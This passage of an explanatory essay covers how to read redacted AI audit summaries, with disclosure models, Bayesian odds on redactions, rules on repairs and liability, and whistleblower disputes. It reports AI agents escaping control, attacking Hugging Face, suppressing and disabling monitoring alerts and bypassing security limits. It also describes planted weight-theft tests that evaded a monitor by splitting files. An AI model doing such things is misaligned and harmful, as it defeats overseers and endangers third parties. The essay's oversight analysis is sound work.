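| 0 | None above zero | 0 |
| 10 | Below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Below 60 | 30 |
| 50 | All of them | 50 |

With a cost of 10, silence still indicates a low score. With a cost of 30, even a company with an above-average score of 55 stays silent, so a reader who assumed the worst would judge it much too harshly. With a cost of 50, every company stays silent, so silence provides no information.

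How suspicious a gap should make the reader therefore depends on how much harm publishing the missing information would do. Publishing the name of a setting that turns off the monitor would do a lot of harm, so its absence is only weak evidence about the company. Publishing the percentage of sessions monitored would do little, so a reader should be much more suspicious if it is missing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) also summarises a later result of Verrecchia's, that companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. A missing count from the usage logs is therefore more suspicious than a missing staff opinion.

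Readers do not know the true cost of disclosure, and companies have a reason to exaggerate it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) analyses a cost that varies and that only the company knows. The companies that stay silent then include some with good results and high costs, and some with bad results and low costs. The researchers fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that the costs were high on average and varied a good deal. Managers also published many negative surprises, which standard fixed-cost models rule out. Publishing some bad news therefore does not prove that a company has published all of it.

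A company may also be silent because it has nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosure would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell whether the managers have the information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unravelling fails if a sender cannot prove that it has no evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result keeps quiet, and buyers cannot tell that seller from one whose test was inconclusive.

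The effect can be large. Suppose 100 companies can publish their scores for free, but 20 have no score because nobody tested their monitoring. The other 80 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The roughly 25 companies that score below about 31 will not publish. Their average score is 15.5, but readers can't tell them apart from the 20 untested companies, whose expected score is 50. The average for all 45 or so is about 31, so a company with that score gains nothing by publishing it.

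This excuse can apply to a topic that a summary never mentions, because the auditor may not have examined it, but not to a blacked-out passage, where the auditor evidently wrote something. If the audit report lists what the auditor did not examine, as California will require, the excuse is also much weaker for unmentioned topics.

The law can also affect what readers can infer from a company's silence. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled companies that risk being sued for hiding unfavourable information. In their model, this risk leads companies to disclose less good news, because readers trust that a company with bad news would have published it for fear of a lawsuit. An AI company's silence is reassuring in this way only if someone is likely to discover what it hid.

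### Putting a number on a redacted passage

A reader can also work out how likely a redacted passage is to be adverse, meaning that it would make the company look worse. In an invented example, a set of full reports contains 1,000 passages, of which 200 are adverse and 800 are harmless. Companies redact 60 per cent of the adverse passages, because they are embarrassing and sometimes also sensitive, and 30 per cent of the harmless ones.

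For some redacted passages, the auditor states publicly that nothing important was removed. Suppose the auditor always says this about harmless passages and wrongly says it about 20 per cent of adverse ones.

| | Adverse | Harmless | Share adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Redacted | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Redacted, with the auditor's statement | 24 | 240 | 9% |

Redaction raises the probability that a passage is adverse from one in five to one in three, and the auditor's statement then lowers it to about one in eleven. These figures come from Bayes' theorem, which is easy to apply by hand using odds. The odds that a passage is adverse start at 1 to 4. Companies are twice as likely to redact an adverse passage as a harmless one, so redaction doubles the odds to 1 to 2. The auditor is one-fifth as likely to make the statement about an adverse passage as about a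 harmless one, so the statement lowers the odds to 1 to 10.

The answer depends heavily on these assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes only what it describes.

| Assumption | Probability after redaction | Probability after the auditor's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 33% | 9% |
| Companies redact 30% of both kinds | 20% | 5% |
| Companies redact 90% of adverse passages and 10% of harmless ones | 69% | 31% |
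| Half of all passages are adverse | 67% | 29% |
| The auditor wrongly makes the statement in 60% of adverse cases | 33% | 23% |
| The auditor makes the statement whatever the passage contains | 33% | 33% |

The last row describes an auditor who would sign anything, so their statement is worthless. An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract may fall somewhere between that auditor and the one described by the original numbers.

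A missing statement is much better evidence that the redacted passage is not harmless when the auditor usually gives one. Under the original numbers, a missing statement would be alarming, because the auditor always gives one when the passage is harmless. But Illinois does not require such statements, and an auditor there may never give them.

The 20 per cent error rate may also be too low, because a passage can be adverse without changing the auditor's overall conclusion, like the one about phone makers in Facebook's first privacy assessment. A real statement usually covers a whole report, so an auditor who is too lenient about one passage has probably been too lenient about others.

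Nobody has published how often companies actually redact adverse passages, or harmless ones, from AI audits. Someone with the full and redacted versions of many reports could count both. The European Commission has both versions for platform audits, and publishing such a count would not reveal any company's secrets.

### Seven questions, in order

The answers to the earlier questions determine whether the later ones are worth asking. If the auditor checked a different claim from the one a reader cares about, the quality of the evidence matters little.

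1. **Which claim did the auditor check?** The reader should find the exact statement that the auditor's verdict refers to and compare it with the company's original promise. Words such as "standard", "production" and "relevant" often make the checked claim narrower. The verdict may also apply only to a conclusion and not to the company's evidence for it, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have shown.

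2. **Which period does it cover?** The dates of the auditor's visit are not the dates of the records. If the summary omits the second, the records may well be old. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who hold accurate information of different ages and must pay to certify it. Those with recent information pay, while those with sufficiently old information do not.

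3. **What access did the auditor have?** "Reviewed the monitoring policy" describes reading a document, while "compared each cluster's usage log with the monitor's log" describes a test that could have found a gap.

4. **Who chose the evidence?** The reader should look for a sample that the auditor drew at random from complete records, not examples that the company selected.

5. **What could the auditor not test?** Every audit has limits, so a summary that mentions none is incomplete. The reader should look for named systems, months or kinds of failure, because "subject to inherent limitations" could appear in any report.

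6. **Who redacted the report, and who wrote the summary?** The word "we" is a useful clue. If it refers to the company, the reader should look for the auditor's own words.

7. **What did the company fix, and who confirmed it?** A repair has a date and a test result. Without them, "addressed" could mean that engineers solved the problem or that managers held a meeting about it.

### A summary, sentence by sentence

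The left-hand column contains a complete public summary from the imaginary developer. The other columns apply the seven questions to each sentence.

| Summary | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| "An independent auditor examined our internal monitoring from April to June." | An outsider did some work on this subject. | That the auditor had no ties to the company. The summary gives no name and does not mention who paid. |
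| "The auditor had access to relevant systems, documents and staff." | The auditor had some access of each kind. | That the auditor could read every cluster's usage log. The company may have decided what was relevant. |
| "In March, our monitor received the large majority of internal sessions on our most capable model." | The monitor received well over half the sessions in one month. | That the company monitors all internal use, that other months were similar, or that every cluster had some monitoring. |
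| "The auditor checked 60 sessions from our coding tools, and the monitor had received all of them." | If the auditor drew them at random, the monitor probably received more than 95 per cent of sessions from those tools. | Anything about other systems. If the company picked the sessions, the result says little even about the coding tools. |
| "The monitor caught 37 of 40 planted attempts to copy the model's weights." | The monitor catches most attempts of the kinds that the auditor planted. | A catch rate of 90 per cent. With only 40 tests, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 82 per cent. |
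| "The auditor identified an opportunity to extend monitoring to some research systems." | Some research systems lacked full monitoring. | That the gap was small, recent or harmless, or that managers did not know about it. |
| "We have since addressed this." | The company says it did something. | That the monitor now works on those systems. No outsider has confirmed it. |
| "We removed some details to protect security and trade secrets." | The company chose the redactions and gives two reasons. | That every removal was necessary. The summary does not give their number or subjects. |
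| "The auditor has confirmed that we removed nothing important to its conclusions." | The company reports a favourable statement from the auditor. | That the auditor used these words, or that no adverse detail is missing. |

The 82 per cent figure comes from the same kind of calculation used for random samples of sessions. A monitor with a true catch rate of 82 per cent would still catch at least 37 of 40 attempts about one time in 20. The developer's claim of 90 per cent may be true, but 40 tests are too few to establish it.

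No sentence in the summary is false, but a hurried reader would probably conclude that the monitoring is good and that the company has filled a small gap. A careful reader could get much closer to the full report by connecting two sentences, one about sessions the monitor missed and one about research systems that lacked full monitoring. The missed sessions were probably concentrated on those systems, which would mean that agents there could work with little or no supervision. The reader still could not learn that the monitor missed 12 per cent of sessions, or that a manager had known about the bypass since January.

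### Which gaps to ask about first

The disclosure models are a reason to ask first for the facts that the company could most safely publish. For this summary, these include the percentage of sessions monitored, the date the gap began, and whether the auditor chose the 60 sessions. None of these would help an intruder much, so the company has hardly any innocent reason to withhold them. If it refuses to give them, a reader can reasonably assume that the answers are unfavourable. Asking how three of the planted attempts got past the monitor would be less useful at this stage, because even a company with excellent monitoring would refuse to answer.

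The next step depends on the reader. A journalist can put the same questions to the auditor and ask whether the company's confidentiality terms prevent an answer. A large customer can ask to read more of the report under a confidentiality agreement, as companies already do with SOC 2 reports, and can refuse to sign a contract without it. An investor can ask whether the board received the full report and which recommendations management rejected. A legislator can ask a regulator whether anyone there has read the unredacted text. In Illinois, regulators may well not have read it.

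## After publication: checking repairs and punishing false reports

A company can write "we have since addressed this" under an audit finding whether or not its engineers have repaired anything. Readers have reason to believe the claim only if someone tests the repair or the company would suffer for making a false claim.

### Who confirms a repair

OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its "production safeguards", but they had not verified this when they published their summary of the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, Reuters reported in *The Straits Times*. Besides the exploit that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions, they had found a possible way for agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to bypass security limits and act with all of their user's permissions. The public can use Codex, so outside researchers might be able to test that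 repair if they knew how the attack worked. Only someone inside OpenAI can test whether its agents can still hide from the monitor. OpenAI's claim covered only production safeguards, so it is also unclear whether the company had patched its experimental systems.

Under the Illinois Act, an auditor must explain material deviations and include any recommendations for improvement, but developers do not have to follow the recommendations, reply to them or let the auditor return. Online platforms in the EU must at least reply. The next annual audit might reveal that a weakness is still there, but that audit could be up to a year away, and a different firm might do it.

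Testing a repair is usually much less work than finding the flaw. Suppose the imaginary developer connects its research cluster to the monitor in June. The auditor can draw 299 random sessions from the cluster's July usage log, and if the monitor received them all, fewer than 1 per cent of sessions probably still bypass it. The auditor should also repeat the three planted thefts that the monitor missed, with variations. In those attempts the agent sent the model's weights in pieces of less than 2 megabytes, and an engineer might have fixed only that case by telling the monitor to flag pieces of that size.

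Two more checks are easy to forget. Someone should search the logs from before June for agents that exploited the gap, since closing it does not address a theft that happened in April. Someone should also repeat the coverage test a few months later, because an engineer may turn the monitor off again when it slows down an experiment.

The original auditor is usually the best one to do all this because it has already seen the flaw, unless it also designed the repair. METR may soon examine OpenAI's monitoring again, since ITPro lists monitoring as the subject of one of METR's two assessments under the November agreements. That would be a good time to retest the flaws from the summer, but ITPro mentions no plan to do so.

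### Twelve months to put things right

US law gives financial audit firms a deadline for fixing some faults. When the PCAOB, their regulator, inspects a firm, it publishes the faults it found in individual audits without naming the clients. Under section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it must at first keep private its criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as staff training and supervision. If the firm satisfies the PCAOB within twelve months of the report's date that it has dealt with these criticisms, they stay private permanently. Otherwise, the PCAOB publishes them.

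This rule is attractive because the firm can avoid embarrassment only by making the repair, and the regulator decides whether it has. An Illinois developer has to publish its auditor's findings within 30 days whether or not it repairs anything, so publication gives it less reason to make repairs quickly.

One drawback of the rule is that the public never learns about weaknesses that a firm repaired, even if they had affected audits for years. Another is that publication can be slow. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008.

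Twelve months would be too long for AI developers, which may release three major models in that time. Ninety days seems more suitable. Google's Project Zero, a security team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details.

A more serious problem is that the rule makes public the weaknesses that have not been fixed. This does little harm when the weakness is poor training at an accounting firm, but it could be dangerous when the weakness is a way to turn off a monitor. An AI version of the rule should therefore disclose that a weakness exists, how large it is, and that the company missed its deadline, but keep the method of exploiting it secret until it is fixed.

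A regulator would need the full report to run such a scheme, and none clearly has a right to it. In the meantime, auditors could put a weaker version in their contracts, with terms that let them publish a short list after 90 days of the findings the company had repaired, had not repaired, or had not let them retest. The list would need no technical detail, so the company would have little excuse for redacting it.

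### What a false statement costs

The Illinois Act forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban could also apply to a blog post, an interview, or a false claim that a problem has been repaired, because it is not limited to the documents the Act requires. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

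The developer has to meet both conditions. Suppose the imaginary developer's press officer wrote "we monitor all internal use" in February and sincerely believed it. An engineer had reported the bypass to the head of monitoring in January, so a court could decide that the company's statement was unreasonable. If the company repeats the statement after receiving the auditor's full report, which includes the 88 per cent figure, it has hardly any defence. An audit can therefore restrict what a company may safely claim even if the public never sees the figure. The company has to keep the unredacted report, and the Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit.

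| Law | Who can sue | Possible payments | Is good faith a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | The Attorney General | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
| California SB 53 | The Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
| California Unfair Competition Law | The Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Up to $2,500 per violation in government cases, plus the return of money | Generally no |
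| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC | Usually nothing for a first deception, then penalties for breaking an order | No |

The penalties in the two AI laws are very small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. A developer with annual revenue just above the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million in about 17 hours and $3 million in a little over two days. One with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in about ten minutes.

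Illinois sets the same maximum penalties for a developer that fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework, or skips the audit. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost at least $1 million, so a developer might pay less for skipping its first audit than for commissioning one. Most developers would presumably still commission it, because customers and investors would notice if they didn't. The total penalty could grow if a court treated every misleading sentence as a separate violation, but the Act has no rule for counting violations.

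The FTC can act against deceptive claims in almost any industry, but only if the claim is likely to affect consumers' decisions. A promise to keep conversations private clearly meets this test, but a promise to monitor internal agents may not, because few people choose a chatbot for that reason, though a business customer might care. The FTC also usually has to obtain an order before it can seek penalties, as it did with Facebook.

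California's Unfair Competition Law has the lowest penalty of these laws, at up to $2,500 per violation, but a single case can involve a huge number of violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and the state's false advertising law. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

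### California's suit against OpenAI

California used this older law when its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. That page does not cite SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for penalties, while the state also wants a court to change how OpenAI works.

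The unfair competition claim depends partly on OpenAI's public statements. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave assurances that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and had sandboxes (isolated testing environments) strong enough to keep models from doing damage outside. The state calls these statements misleading. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. An auditor with access to the testing environment could have checked most of OpenAI's assurances before July.

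The nuisance claim depends less on what OpenAI said. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises it as arguing that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A company that had made no public promises could face the same claim.

The complaint also describes how little the state has learned so far. OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office said the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California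 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). If this is accurate, even a prosecutor with a subpoena may have to work from redacted documents, at least until a court orders otherwise.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He called the company's response to the attack extensive and transparent, citing its technical reports, the independent reports and stronger safeguards.

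The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property gained unfairly, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

Four advocacy groups had sued four days earlier under the same law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. It cites the Hugging Face attack and others, including an agent's attempt to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library. Unlike Illinois's AI Act, California's older Unfair Competition Law lets private groups sue, but these groups will probably have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which is difficult when an agent attacked someone else.

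### Does liability make companies publish less?

Lawyers often advise clients to say as little as possible, and the California suit shows why, because OpenAI's disclosures gave the state material to quote. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a company research report, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

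The AI statutes deal with part of this problem by penalising companies that fail to publish required information as well as those that publish false information. In Illinois, a large developer that fails to publish a required document faces the same maximum penalty as one that publishes a misleading document. The good-faith exception protects companies that make honest mistakes, and the redaction clause lets them withhold secrets without breaking the law. Companies send reports of safety incidents to the state, and these reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, so reporting an incident does not give the details to every potential plaintiff.

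These rules don't cover disclosures that no law requires, such as the research report, which may be among the most useful things a company publishes. They also do little to prevent vague claims. The imaginary developer could replace "we monitor all internal use" with "we take a layered approach to monitoring", which would be hard to prove false. The auditor's finding of 88 per cent would then be the only precise statement left, which is a good reason to require such a finding.

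Legislators could also reduce the penalty for a company that corrects its own false statement before anyone else discovers it. The reduction should apply only to the penalty for the false statement. If it also applied to the conduct the company disclosed, a company could do something dangerous, confess and avoid most of the consequences.

### Employees who report

Regulators can pursue a false statement only if someone discovers it is false, and an employee is often the first to know. Illinois forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. These employees may report to the state's emergency management agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a similarly protected colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous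 internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and inform directors every quarter.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer who noticed the imaginary developer's unmonitored cluster might not qualify. If the company promises only "appropriate" monitoring in its framework, she may also have no clear violation to report. The Act sets no civil penalty for retaliation and gives employees no right to sue, so she would have to rely on other laws, such as the state's general Whistleblower Act. California's SB 53 helps employees more in court, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

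Neither AI law lists outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report. A dispute at OpenAI shows why that matters. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

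Balesni's account is similar. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

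OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three researchers for raising safety concerns, and that an investigation found all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It also says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to that person to disappear.

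Disappearing messages prove little, because people who work on security often use them, but they make it harder for the researchers to show that they shared nothing secret. OpenAI could have a legitimate reason for dismissing the researchers, since a competitor would gain a lot from a leaked design. OpenAI has not published what it thinks they disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

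The researchers warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues, and they feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a reason to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The warning about their colleagues is harder to discount. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid it, so their safest course is to tell evaluators only what a manager has approved.

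Written rules would help both employees and companies. The Hindustan Times reports that, under a deal announced in October, Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. An Anthropic engineer can therefore discuss an unmonitored cluster with METR and knows to leave out the model's design. Legislators could add legal protection by putting the auditor on the list of people employees may report to. The Illinois auditor already has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, so employees would be pointing it to evidence the company should have provided anyway.
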